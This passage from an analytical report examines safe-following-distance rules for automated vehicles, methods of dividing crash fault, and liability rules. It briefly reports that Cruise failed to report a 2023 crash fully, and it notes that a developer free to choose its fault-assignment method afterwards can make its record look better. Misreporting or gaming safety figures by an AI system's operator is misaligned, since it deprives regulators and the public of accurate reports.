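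Regulators have set a few values. The slides cite a German regulation that lets designers assume vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. With that value, the machine in the example would have had to keep a gap of 16.4 metres from the start. The UN adopted its first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems are safe through a structured argument called a safety case. A company that relied on RSS would presumably have to defend its chosen parameters in its safety case.

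A common value of b_f matters because the rear car has to plan for that much braking and the front car must not exceed it. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, point out that IEEE 2846 does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles are safe together. They use a line of braking cars to show how testing vehicles separately can go wrong.

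To put numbers on their example, suppose all cars travel at 20 metres per second with gaps of 20 metres. A regulator tests each new model in front of and behind a reference car, which responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

- Model A responds in 0.9 seconds and brakes at 6. Behind the reference car, it stops with 2 metres to spare.
- Model B responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8. When it brakes in front of the reference car, the reference car stops with 1.7 metres to spare.

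Both models also pass the test when the order is reversed. But if A follows B on the road and B brakes hard, A needs 51.3 metres to stop and has only 45. Neither company broke a rule, and neither could have found the problem by testing its own car against the reference.

Li and colleagues propose a stricter test as a remedy. A new model must brake no harder than the hardest-braking reference car. It must also stop within the longest distance that any reference car needs, unless it can safely follow even the strongest braker possible. B would fail the braking condition, and A would fail the stopping condition. The test amounts to a shared convention about braking, which a common b_f would also provide.

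### Slopes, ice and tired brakes

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) checked the RSS formula against the physics of real roads. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, paid for the work and employed Weast, so the criticism did not come from a rival.

Koopman and colleagues found that the safe-distance formula misses some collisions. It compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough if the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. But a rear car with better brakes could hit the front car partway through the stop, even if its calculated stopping point is further back. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the front car is an old truck that brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the rear car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8. The formula allows a gap of zero, but the cars get about 1.9 metres closer before the rear car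 slows to the front car's speed. Koopman and colleagues add a term for such cases, which would be easy to adopt.

Variation in braking is much harder to deal with. On a 10 percent descent, gravity reduces the deceleration the brakes can achieve by about 1 metre per second squared. If the machine in the first example is still on such a slope when the front car brakes on level ground, the gap it needs grows from 11.4 to about 16.5 metres. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn, which leaves less for braking. Brakes also weaken when they overheat or get wet. Even on the same stretch of road, the front car's tyres may be on a cleared track while the follower's are on ice a little to one side.

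Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum gap at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour) for many combinations of braking rates. These are some of their results, with braking rates given as fractions of g, the acceleration due to gravity.

| Hardest braking by the front car | Own car brakes at 0.6 g or more | At 0.3 g or more | At 0.05 g or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 g | 8.8 m | 68.2 m | 663.5 m |
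| 1.0 g | 40.5 m | 100.1 m | 695.3 m |
| No limit | 72.4 m | 131.9 m | 727.2 m |

A single gap that was safe in every cell would be more than 700 metres. Drivers would not tolerate that on a dry summer day, and other cars would immediately fill the space.

They propose dividing the car's operating conditions into many small sets, such as dry level motorway or hills with patches of ice, and proving a safe gap for each. The software then chooses the set that seems to apply, and can use indirect evidence such as a forecast of frost before a bridge. The same method can cover blocked views. In one of their examples, a car slows down when children are nearby, and slows much more when a ball rolls into the street. This is closer than the basic rule to the careful driving that Koopman found lacking in Santa Monica.

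Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this might look like moving the uncertainty around, and to some extent it is, since the proof now holds only if the software has chosen the right set. But engineers can test how often the software classifies an icy road as dry, whereas they cannot usefully test a proof that relies on an unstated assumption of good grip.

Some events violate the assumptions of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in any weather. A boulder may fall in front of the lead car and stop it faster than any brakes could. The lead car may also swerve at the last moment and reveal a stationary vehicle. A follower who obeys every rule can still hit that vehicle, because RSS lets a designer assume that the car ahead is keeping its own safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this risk because avoiding it would mean keeping one's full braking distance from every car ahead.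 They estimate that distance at about 45 metres at 30 metres per second, which is more than many motorway drivers leave.

### How often people break the distances

People often drive closer than safe-distance rules allow. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) applied a safe-distance rule with a one-second reaction time to recorded traffic from Germany and China. Drivers in the German data were too close about 8 percent of the time. In both countries' data, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. An earlier study that left out the reaction time found far fewer violations.

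*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) examined 14.3 million data points from recordings that Waymo released. Just over half of drivers followed the paper's distance rule strictly, and most of the rest violated it only slightly. Some of the apparent violations were detection errors in which two vehicles seemed to overlap.

Neither study tested RSS under that name, and their rates would change with the parameters. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applied the RSS formula to drone recordings of German motorways. It set b_r so that the result roughly matched the half-the-speedometer rule, which gives 50 metres at 100 kilometres per hour. This is a reasonable way to keep a formula close to what people consider careful, but it also shows how much the safe distance depends on the chosen parameters.

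People can drive too close for years without a crash, because the formula protects against the hardest braking that the designer assumes, and the car ahead almost never brakes that hard. Frequent violations therefore do not mean that the rule is wrong, and a count of them is a poor measure of expected harm. A simple count also treats all violations alike, although a car that is half a metre inside the limit for a second adds very little risk and one that tailgates at motorway speed adds a lot.

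The lane changes are a more practical problem. If a quarter of them leave too little room, other drivers will repeatedly put an automated car in danger. Braking hard each time would annoy its passengers and endanger the car behind. Under Mobileye's guide, the car needs to brake only moderately after a cut-in, enough to restore the gap before long. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS only as a secondary check. Its main model of a careful driver varies how hard it brakes, which the paper describes as closer to how people drive than a switch between safe and unsafe.

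*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run outside the vehicle. Any network delay would then count towards the response time. In the machine example, an extra tenth of a second adds 2.7 metres to the gap.

### Reachable sets

RSS has a separate formula for each kind of situation, whereas reachability methods use one general calculation. A vehicle's *forward reachable set* contains every state it could reach by a given time, and a plan is safe if the car's planned positions never overlap with any other road user's reachable set.

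Taken literally, this would stop a car from using an ordinary two-lane road, because any oncoming driver could swerve across the centre line. Matthias Althoff and colleagues therefore exclude some behaviour, which Naumann and colleagues describe as anything that would make the other party solely responsible for an accident. The predicted set of positions for the oncoming car then stays on its own side of the road.

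Pek, Althoff and colleagues (2020) turned this into a check that runs while the car drives. The planner proposes a short stretch of driving. The software computes everywhere other road users could lawfully be during that stretch and confirms that the car would avoid all those places. It also looks for an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop in the lane, that the car could safely perform at the end of the stretch. If both checks succeed, the car drives the stretch. If either fails, it performs the emergency manoeuvre already checked in the previous round. The safety argument is an induction, like the one for RSS, because the car never enters a new stretch without a safe way out of it.

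When another road user breaks a traffic rule, the software can stop assuming that this person will obey it and compute a larger set of possible movements. This gives the car a principled way to respond to bad driving, though the response may come too late to help. The method also handles unusual road layouts without a new definition for each. But it needs much more computation, and Li and colleagues warn that approximation errors build up as the software predicts further ahead.

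Rules based on the law also need parameters, because a traffic code may specify who must give way but rarely specifies what running speed to assume for a pedestrian.

*Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) puts these methods into one mathematical framework, where they differ mainly in what they assume about the other driver. The most cautious treats the other driver as an opponent trying to cause a crash. In the paper's simplified version of RSS, both cars brake at fixed rates. Most of the researchers worked at Nvidia, whose Safety Force Field is one of the methods compared, and they did not name a best method. In one example, a car merges into a lane where another is already travelling fast. If the model allows the car in the lane only mild braking and steering, the merging car has to leave more room, so setting a limit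 on what one party can do also decides who must take care.

In a later paper, *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) tried to learn such limits from data. They recorded how people steer and brake when weaving through motorway traffic, and used this to restrict what the other driver might do. The resulting rule was less conservative than common alternatives. But the method learns from safe, collision-free driving and assumes that drivers never get into situations where they could not avoid a crash, so it leaves out the drivers a safety rule most needs to allow for.

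### The distance between robots and people

Factories have used a similar calculation for robots that work near people without a fence. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, sets a protective separation distance. If the person's speed and the robot's speed stay constant until the robot starts to brake, the formula is roughly

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's approach speed and v_r is now the robot's speed. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop, and B is the distance it moves while stopping. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the designer assumes 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

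Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then needs 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to stop. In those 0.4 seconds the person could move 64 centimetres, and the arm would move 10 centimetres before it brakes. If C and Z add up to 20 centimetres, the robot must begin to stop when the person is 1.09 metres away.

The formula makes much more pessimistic assumptions about the worker than RSS makes about the driver ahead, and puts more of the burden on the machine. It assumes that the person walks straight at the robot and never slows down, so it requires no proper response from the worker. It also adds a distance to allow for measurement error, which the basic RSS formula does not, and car makers could copy that term.

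The factory rule of stopping the robot when someone gets too close is harder to apply to cars. A stopped robot arm is usually harmless, and the factory loses only a few seconds of work. A car that stopped whenever somebody might walk into its path would never get down a shopping street, and stopping on a motorway would create a new danger. Even in the factory, the guarantee depends on how people behave. If somebody ran at the robot at 4 metres per second, the safe separation would be about 2 metres, nearly twice what the formula provides.

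## Dividing fault among the agents involved

Safe-distance rules specify what each road user must do, so after a crash an investigator can ask who broke them. The answer matters when setting a safety target, because the target can count all the harm an agent is involved in or only the harm that is the agent's fault.

The main argument for counting only the harms an agent is at fault for is that its developer can't control what others do. A fleet's involvement rate rises when the fleet moves to a city with worse drivers, and a target as strict as Mobileye's can't be met unless it excludes the deaths that other people cause.

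Assigning fault also helps engineers find defects. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, used a learning algorithm that controls a simulated pedestrian and the noise in a car's sensors, and is rewarded for producing likely collisions. With this reward alone, the algorithm mostly found crashes that were not the car's fault, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a passing car. The researchers then rewarded only collisions in which the car had broken RSS for more than a set share of the time. In most of the crashes found this way, the car had driven improperly for over a quarter of the simulation. One crash exposed a defect worth fixing, in which sensor noise kept the car from stopping at all for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

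A general formula covers both kinds of target:

at-fault rate = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / exposure

Here wᵢ is the agent's share of the fault for harmful event i, from 0 to 1. If every share is 1, the result is the involvement rate. Otherwise, the result depends on who sets the shares and how.

One crash shows how much the methods differ. A robotaxi follows another car on a motorway, at a distance that RSS accepts. The car ahead blocks its view of a broken-down car in the same lane, then swerves around that car at the last moment. The robotaxi cannot swerve because there is a car beside it. It brakes too late and hits the broken-down car.

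### Rules that name who is responsible

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if it did not make the proper response when the situation became dangerous, regardless of who hit whom. If the front car rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold the front car responsible. If a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light, an approaching car must brake if it still has room to stop, but it is not responsible for hitting the pedestrian if it no longer has room.

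RSS classifies each party in a crash separately as responsible or not, so both can be responsible. When nothing blocks either party's view, at least one must be responsible, because two parties who both comply with RSS cannot collide.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a crash like the one above to show that blocked views create an exception. The robotaxi was entitled to assume the car ahead would keep its distance, so it broke no rule. The car ahead broke one but didn't hit anyone, and "it is not clear if we can blame it". A target based on RSS responsibility might therefore not count this crash against anyone.

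The gap would be more troubling if the robotaxi were the car that swerved. Waymo's published comparison excludes any crash in which its car made no contact, even if somebody alleges that the car contributed. Waymo does this because police records of human crashes also leave out such vehicles, which is a sound reason. But if a robotaxi swerved late to avoid an obstacle and the driver behind hit the obstacle, the crash would add nothing to the involvement rate and perhaps nothing to the at-fault rate.

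### Asking what would have changed the outcome

A more general approach asks whether the crash would still have happened if one party had acted differently. This simple test fails when causes overlap. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, although the votes together did. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by defining a degree of responsibility:

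degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's act became decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides, which would make the result 6–5 and every remaining vote for the winner decisive. Each voter's degree is therefore 1/6. In an election that ended 6–5, each winning vote has a degree of 1. An act that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

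The robotaxi's ordinary following distance, the late swerve and the broken-down car were each necessary for the motorway crash, so k is 0 and each gets a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 3, so they can't serve directly as shares of one crash.

Overlapping causes create a worse problem for a safety target. If two badly parked vehicles both hide a pedestrian from an approaching driver, and either alone would have been enough, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. With ten such vehicles, each would have a degree of 1/10. A badly parked robotaxi would therefore score better when more of the vehicles around it were also badly parked.

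Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that in law, what somebody should have known may matter more than what they did know.

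Blame suits the motorway crash better because the robotaxi could not see the broken-down car. If it should have put the chance of such a crash at 1 in 100,000, its degree of blame is 0.00001. Someone still has to estimate that probability. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) also considers a definition of cause that takes account of what is normal. Keeping an ordinary distance is normal and swerving at the last second is not, so this definition would probably attribute more of the crash to the car ahead.

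To get shares that add up to one, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, start from a recording of the crash. At each moment, they suppose that some group S of the agents had taken the safest available action while the others did what they really did. From the next moment on, everyone acts as safely as possible. Let u(S) be the probability of a crash under these conditions, summed over all the moments. Agent i's contribution is

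φᵢ = average of [u(S) − u(S together with i)]

The average, φᵢ, covers every order in which the agents could join the group. It is agent i's Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result. Agent i's share of responsibility is φᵢ divided by the sum of these values for all agents.

Niu and colleagues tried this on three crash scenarios from NHTSA, which they rebuilt in a driving simulator:

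| Crash | Shares of responsibility |
|---|---|
| A car hits a standing pedestrian while another car drives alongside | 1 for the car that hit the pedestrian, 0 for the other car |
| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle, with a third vehicle nearby | 0.5 for the car, 0.5 for the motorcycle, 0 for the third vehicle |
| A car leaving a petrol station collides with a truck on the highway | 1 for the car, 0 for the truck |

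The calculation splits fault for the U-turn crash equally because either party could have prevented it by stopping. Whichever joins the group first removes the whole risk, and each comes first in half of the possible orders. The calculation ignores who had the right of way, though many people would put more of the fault on the driver who turned across the motorcycle's path. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out law and social norms. It doesn't yet handle chain collisions, a gap that would also limit its use for long sequences of decisions by software agents.

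The truck gets zero because the researchers modelled it with no alternative to driving straight on in its lane. If they had let it brake, and braking had been enough to prevent the crash, the truck and the car would have had 0.5 each, like the car and the motorcycle.

In the motorway crash, this method would assign all the fault to the robotaxi, because at the last moment when the collision could still have been prevented, only the robotaxi's braking would have prevented it. The method determines the safest action from the positions of all the vehicles, including any that the robotaxi can't see. It would therefore blame the robotaxi for failing to react to a hidden car, which is the opposite of the RSS result.

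Focusing on the last moment also hides earlier mistakes. Vehicles in these simulations always move as intended, so a reckless approach adds nothing to a car's share of fault as long as perfect driving by everyone could still prevent a crash. A car that speeds past a school might be assigned no fault for speeding until a collision is almost unavoidable.

### Shares learned from traffic

Drivers already divide the work of avoiding each other, mostly without thinking about it. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023), Cosner, Chen and colleagues tried to learn that division from recorded traffic.

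Their safety margin for two cars is the smallest distance between them over the next second if both keep their speed and direction, minus 0.4 metres. The margin may shrink, but only slowly when it is already small. If it would shrink faster than the limit by some amount D, the two cars have to make up the difference by braking or steering:

car i's contribution ≥ D/2 + γᵢ, where γ₁ + γ₂ ≥ 0

When both γ values are zero, each car must contribute half of D. A car with a positive γ must contribute more. For example, if D is 2 metres per second and γ is 0.8 for the rear car and −0.8 for the front car, the rear car must contribute 1.8 metres per second and the front car 0.2. Because the two γ values always add up to at least zero, the contributions cover D if both cars do their part.

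Cosner and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate γ from traffic in Boston's Seaport district. The network sensibly gave more responsibility to a car behind than to one in front, and more to a car stopped at a junction than to one already crossing it. In 120 simulated scenarios, a car using the learned shares had a safety violation in one (0.8 percent), compared with three (2.5 percent) for a car using an even split. A difference of two scenarios is only weak evidence that learning helped.

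Cosner and colleagues also used the network to analyse two crashes. In one, a car ran into another from behind at a junction, and the rear car had the larger share and the more serious violations. In the other, a car turned onto a road in front of an approaching car, which kept accelerating and hit it. The turning car had the larger share at first, but the shares became similar as it entered the lane. They concluded that the turn was irresponsible but that the accelerating driver was "ultimately culpable". They describe such analysis as subjective, and someone defending the accelerating driver might well disagree with their conclusion.

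Learned shares also reflect what drivers do, which is not always what they should do. If people in Boston habitually force their way into traffic, a network trained on their driving may assign responsibility as if that were fair. The study included no pedestrians, whose safety depends heavily on how much care drivers take. In the motorway crash, the network would probably give the robotaxi more responsibility than the broken-down car, because the robotaxi was behind. Like the Shapley method, the network assumes that each car can observe the other.

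### People who read the crash reports

For the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' crash descriptions and answered yes, maybe or no to whether the automated vehicle was the primary contributor. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered yes or maybe for 23 of the 159 possibly reportable crashes, or 14 percent.

The researchers did not judge fault solely by which vehicle struck the other. Among 53 front-to-rear crashes, the automated vehicle struck another in only 3 but was judged a likely or possible primary contributor in 7. So in at least four of those seven, the researchers thought the automated vehicle might be mainly to blame even though it had not struck the vehicle ahead. This approach is more discerning than always blaming the rear driver, but the study doesn't set out criteria for a primary contributor.

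The researchers judged Waymo's driverless cars to be at fault in 5 of 64 crashes and possibly at fault in another 5. Over about 50 million miles, that gives 0.1 at-fault crashes per million miles, or 0.2 if the possible cases are included, compared with 1.28 for all 64 crashes.

Teoh and colleagues did not judge fault in the human crashes, but their data allow a rough comparison. If exactly one vehicle is at fault in every human crash, human drivers are at fault in all their single-vehicle crashes, half of their involvements in two-vehicle crashes and at most a third of the rest, or about 2.2 times per million miles. Waymo's at-fault rate would then be about 90 percent lower than the human rate, even counting the crashes in which it was only maybe at fault, while its involvement rate is 68 percent lower. The estimate rests on only ten Waymo crashes, but it shows how much better a company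 can look by changing the measure.

Readers like these could reasonably give any of the three answers about the motorway crash. The table shows the conclusion each method would probably lead to.

| Method | Robotaxi | Car that swerved | Broken-down car |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | Not responsible | Broke a rule, but responsibility unclear | Not responsible |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
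| Niu and colleagues' shares | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosner and colleagues' learned shares | Larger share | Not in the pair that collided | Smaller share |
| IIHS readers | Yes, maybe or no | Not assessed | Not assessed |

Depending on the method used to divide fault, the same crash could add 0 or 1 to the robotaxi's at-fault total. An at-fault target is therefore ambiguous without a specified method, and a developer who can choose the method afterwards has considerable control over the result.

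### Insurance claims

Insurers already decide fault in large numbers of crashes. In a third-party liability claim, someone who holds the insured vehicle responsible demands money. A driver who runs into a stationary robotaxi usually has little basis for such a claim, so counting claims gives more weight to crashes in which the robotaxi was at fault.

Swiss Re's study with Waymo used this measure. Over about 25 million driverless miles, it found 92 percent fewer injury claims and 88 percent fewer property damage claims than for human-driven vehicles. Waymo reports a smaller reduction, 82 percent, in injury crashes regardless of fault. One would expect a gap in that direction if other people cause most of Waymo's remaining crashes, although the two injury figures cover different periods and outcomes.

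Claims also depend on how people and companies behave after a crash. A robotaxi company has video from all around the car, so it can defeat weak claims that a human driver might have to settle. It could also pay injured people directly before they file a claim. Either practice would lower the claim rate without preventing a crash. The rate rises when an insurer pays a small claim against a blameless driver because a defence would cost more, and it may rise if people are readier to claim against a large company than against a neighbour. Claims can also arrive long after the crash, which makes recent driving look safer than it was.

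To explain the whole reduction in injury claims against Waymo, better evidence and tougher lawyers would have had to eliminate more than nine in ten of them, which is hard to believe. If they had halved all claims, the reductions without that advantage would still have been 84 percent for injuries and 76 percent for property damage. But the number of claims would make a poor formal target, because a company could meet it partly by hiring better lawyers.

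### The Cruise crash

In October 2023 a human driver's car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her. Teoh and colleagues say the dragging likely injured her further, and they name this crash as one of two that were enough to shut down automated driving programmes.

If an analyst assigns fault for the event as a whole, the human driver may well get nearly all of it, since the robotaxi would not have touched the injured woman without the first impact. That division is reasonable for the injuries from the first impact, but much less so for those from the dragging, which the robotaxi could have prevented by staying still.

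Most of the methods handle this badly unless the analyst treats the dragging as a separate harm. Niu and colleagues' model treats a crash as final once the agents have reached an unsafe state, so the calculation would end at the first collision. If applied to the dragging alone, the model would assign all the fault to the robotaxi, because nobody else could have stopped the dragging. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give the human driver and the robotaxi each a degree of responsibility of 1 for those injuries, since the dragging needed both the first impact and the robotaxi's movement. Cosner and colleagues' network does not include pedestrians.

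RSS is useful here because its ban on setting off at an unsafe distance would apply when the distance is zero. But the ban only helps if the car detects that somebody is there. RSS also defines responsibility in terms of duties before a collision, so a developer would have to extend the definition to cover what the car does afterwards.

The case also shows how much a judgement of fault depends on the account of the crash. Cruise failed to report the crash fully, and NHTSA later announced a consent order with the company. A careful reader of an account that ended with the first impact would probably have concluded that the robotaxi was not the primary contributor.

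### Blameless agents that still cause harm

The main objection to at-fault targets is that an agent can be blameless and still make the road more dangerous. Suppose a fleet has 100 harmful events over some mileage and is at fault in 20 of them. Its developers then make the cars brake hard at the slightest doubt. Over the same mileage, the fleet's at-fault events fall to 10, but more drivers run into it from behind, and the events that are other people's fault rise from 80 to 100. The at-fault rate has halved, but the total number of harmful events has risen by 10 percent.

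RSS would not rule this out. It limits how hard the front car may brake, but a car that brakes at the limit for a plastic bag breaks no rule. A car could also stay blameless by changing lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that interpretation of careful driving because the car would block traffic, but their objection concerns usefulness, not fault.

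A blameless agent might also do nothing about harm it could easily prevent. RSS addresses this in its fifth rule, on avoidable accidents. Once another road user has failed to respond properly, the software assumes it will carry on as before and looks for a permitted manoeuvre that avoids a collision and ends the danger. If the car does not take such a manoeuvre when one exists, it becomes responsible too, even though somebody else started the conflict.

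This answers much of the objection, but the duty applies only once the situation is already dangerous. It therefore does not cover the calm early driving that prevented most of the avoidable collisions in Waymo's Chandler simulations. It also covers only manoeuvres that avoid the collision altogether. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour before hitting a child would not qualify, though the child might then suffer a bruise instead of a broken leg.

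A regulator could widen the duty to cover any harm the agent could reasonably have prevented or reduced, at any stage. The at-fault rate would then come close to measuring preventable harm, and the regulator would need to estimate how much harm a better policy could have prevented. Courts face a similar problem when they divide damages between careless parties.

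## Comparative negligence and each party's incentive to take care

Before a court divides damages between careless parties, it has to decide who was careless. In law, people are *negligent* if they take less than *due care*, the care that a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances. The *Hand formula* turns this into arithmetic. It takes its name from Learned Hand, an American judge who used it in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is due when it costs less than the expected loss it prevents:

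B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability of an accident, and L is the loss if the accident happens. If a better sensor lowers the chance of a 10,000 loss by one percentage point, it prevents an expected loss of 100. A company that leaves the sensor out is negligent if the sensor costs 50, but not if it costs 150, even if the sensor would have prevented the crash.

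Often the injured person was careless too. Under *contributory negligence*, an injured person who was at all at fault recovers nothing. Most American states have replaced this rule with comparative negligence, which reduces the recovery by the injured person's share of the fault. In its *pure* form, someone who was 40 percent at fault for their own loss of 10,000 recovers 6,000, and someone 90 percent at fault still recovers 1,000. The *modified* form works the same way up to a cutoff of about 50 percent, beyond which the injured person recovers nothing. Under *strict liability*, the party that caused the harm pays even if it was careful, although some versions excuse it from paying if the injured person was careless.

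### One accident under different rules

Suppose a company operates a driverless car and a pedestrian crosses the road in front of it. If they collide, the pedestrian loses 10,000 and the company loses nothing. Either side can take care at a cost of 300 (both figures are invented). The company might have the car approach the crossing more slowly, and the pedestrian might wait for a longer gap.

| Who takes care | Chance of an accident | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total cost |
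|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| One side | 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 |
| Both | 4% | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Both sides should take care, because spending 300 on care prevents an expected loss of 600 if the other side is careful and 1,000 if it is careless.

The next table shows what each side can expect to pay under pure comparative negligence if the court splits the loss equally when both were careless.

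| | Pedestrian takes care | Pedestrian takes no care |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes care | Company 300, pedestrian 700 | Company 300, pedestrian 1,000 |
| Company takes no care | Company 1,000, pedestrian 300 | Company 1,000, pedestrian 1,000 |

The company pays less by taking care, whatever the pedestrian does. The same is true of the pedestrian, so both take care and the total cost is 1,000, the lowest possible.

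Both parties would still take care if the court split the fault unequally. Suppose it would put only 10 percent of the fault on the company when both were careless. The company would then pay 200 and could save 100 by skipping care. But the pedestrian would bear the other 1,800 and so would take care, and the company does better to take care when the pedestrian does. Technical methods of dividing fault can give completely different splits for the same crash, but in this example the difference would not change how anyone behaves, as long as the court correctly identifies who took due care.

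Other rules give these results:

| Rule | Who takes care | Company's cost | Pedestrian's cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Pedestrian only | 0 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Strict liability, full compensation, no defence | Company only | 1,300 | 0 | 1,300 |
| Contributory or comparative negligence | Both | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Strict liability, unless the pedestrian was careless | Both | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

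Without liability, the company would gain nothing by spending 300 on care. Under strict liability with no defence, the pedestrian has nothing to gain from care, because the company covers the whole loss whether or not the pedestrian takes care.

A fixed split of every loss would not work either. When the other side is careful, a party's own care prevents an expected loss of 600, so the party gains at least 300 from taking care only if it bears at least half of that loss. The two sides cannot both bear more than half. Negligence rules avoid this problem because a careless company pays a careful pedestrian's whole loss, while a careful company pays nothing.

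The two rules that lead both sides to take care differ in who bears the remaining expected loss of 400. The loss stays with the pedestrian under negligence and falls on the company under strict liability with a defence, though neither did anything wrong.

The example assumes that courts can observe how much care each side took. If they recognised only a quarter of the company's lapses, a careless company facing a careful pedestrian would expect to pay 250, and skipping care would be cheaper than taking it. Driverless cars record their own movements in detail, which should help if the company hands over the records.

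It also assumes that courts set the standard correctly. A further precaution might cost the company 250 and lower the chance of an accident from 4 to 3 percent. It would prevent an expected loss of only 100, so a correct standard would not require it. If a court required it anyway, the company would take it, because spending 550 on care is cheaper than spending 300 and paying an expected 400 in damages. There would be fewer accidents, but the total cost of care and accidents would be 150 higher.

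Finally, the example assumes that money fully compensates the pedestrian, which is false for serious injuries and makes no sense for deaths. People still look before they cross even if they know somebody would pay for a broken leg, so strict liability probably reduces pedestrians' care less than the table suggests. But companies will take too little care if damages are less than the real harm.

### Human care near cautious machines

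Economists have built fuller models in which the maker decides how safe the machine should be and people respond. The best liability rule differs between models, partly because they cover different kinds of accident.

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers roads on which every car drives itself. Suppose two cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the accident costs society $50,000. Under strict liability, each owner pays for the other's loss and is compensated for their own, which leaves each $25,000 worse off, the same as with no liability. Each therefore demands too little safety from manufacturers and travels too many miles. Making manufacturers strictly liable does not change this, because they pass the cost on to their customers in a charge per mile.

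Shavell's remedy is for each side to pay damages to the state. Each owner then bears their own $25,000 loss and pays another $25,000, so both face the full social cost. Victims would rely on their own insurance. In this model, a fault rule for manufacturers would produce safe enough cars, but people would still travel too much, since nobody pays for harm to others when the manufacturer isn't at fault. Shavell also doubts that courts could apply such a rule well, because a judge would have to decide, for example, whether a car's sensors ought to detect black ice.

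The equivalence between strict liability and no liability depends on both sides suffering similar losses, so it does not hold for the pedestrian above, who suffers the whole loss. Shavell accepts that strict liability with a contributory negligence defence may work tolerably well when one side does the harm and the other suffers it. He expects that human drivers sharing the road with automated cars would take proper care under a fault rule but drive too many miles.

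Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, are less optimistic about human care. Their model has a lawmaker who sets standards of care, a single manufacturer that chooses how good its cars' sensors are, and human drivers who choose how careful to be in each encounter. After a crash, the automated car's share of the loss is

share = (d_A / c_A) / (d_A / c_A + d_H / c_H)

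where c is the care that each side took and d is the standard set for it, with A for the automated car and H for the human. If the standards are equal and the car was twice as careful as the human, the car's share is one third.

In the main simulation, human drivers take less care around automated cars than around each other. As automated cars grow from a small share of traffic to about 70 percent, the manufacturer makes them more careful and human drivers become less careful around them. The total crash rate still falls, so the drivers' response offsets only part of the benefit. But if the manufacturer cares mostly about the price of sensors, crashes and social costs rise until automated cars make up about 40 percent of traffic.

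The lawmaker can shift care between human drivers and automated cars by changing the standard each must meet. When the standard for machines is five times as strict as the one for humans, automated cars are very careful and human drivers are not. The standards that minimise total cost are stricter on humans while automated cars are in the minority, and stricter on machines once they are the majority.

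These predictions depend on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that drivers always know whether the other car is automated, and Di and colleagues chose parameters that guarantee a single equilibrium. To compare the model with real crash rates, they divided Waymo's 25 collisions by the 9,359 times a human took over from the software, a poor substitute for the number of encounters. Their formula also makes both sides share the loss even if both exceeded the standard of care, whereas a real negligence rule would not hold a careful defendant liable.

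Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, add a third party. A human operator uses a robot, a bystander may get hurt, and a manufacturer decides how much to spend on making the robot safer. Under their proposed rule, a careless operator pays for the harm and a careless victim bears it. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot had a defect. The expected loss in the model is

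(w × z / r) × p(x, y) × L

where w and z are how much the operator and the victim do, x and y are how careful they are, p becomes smaller as they take more care, and r is the manufacturer's spending on research.

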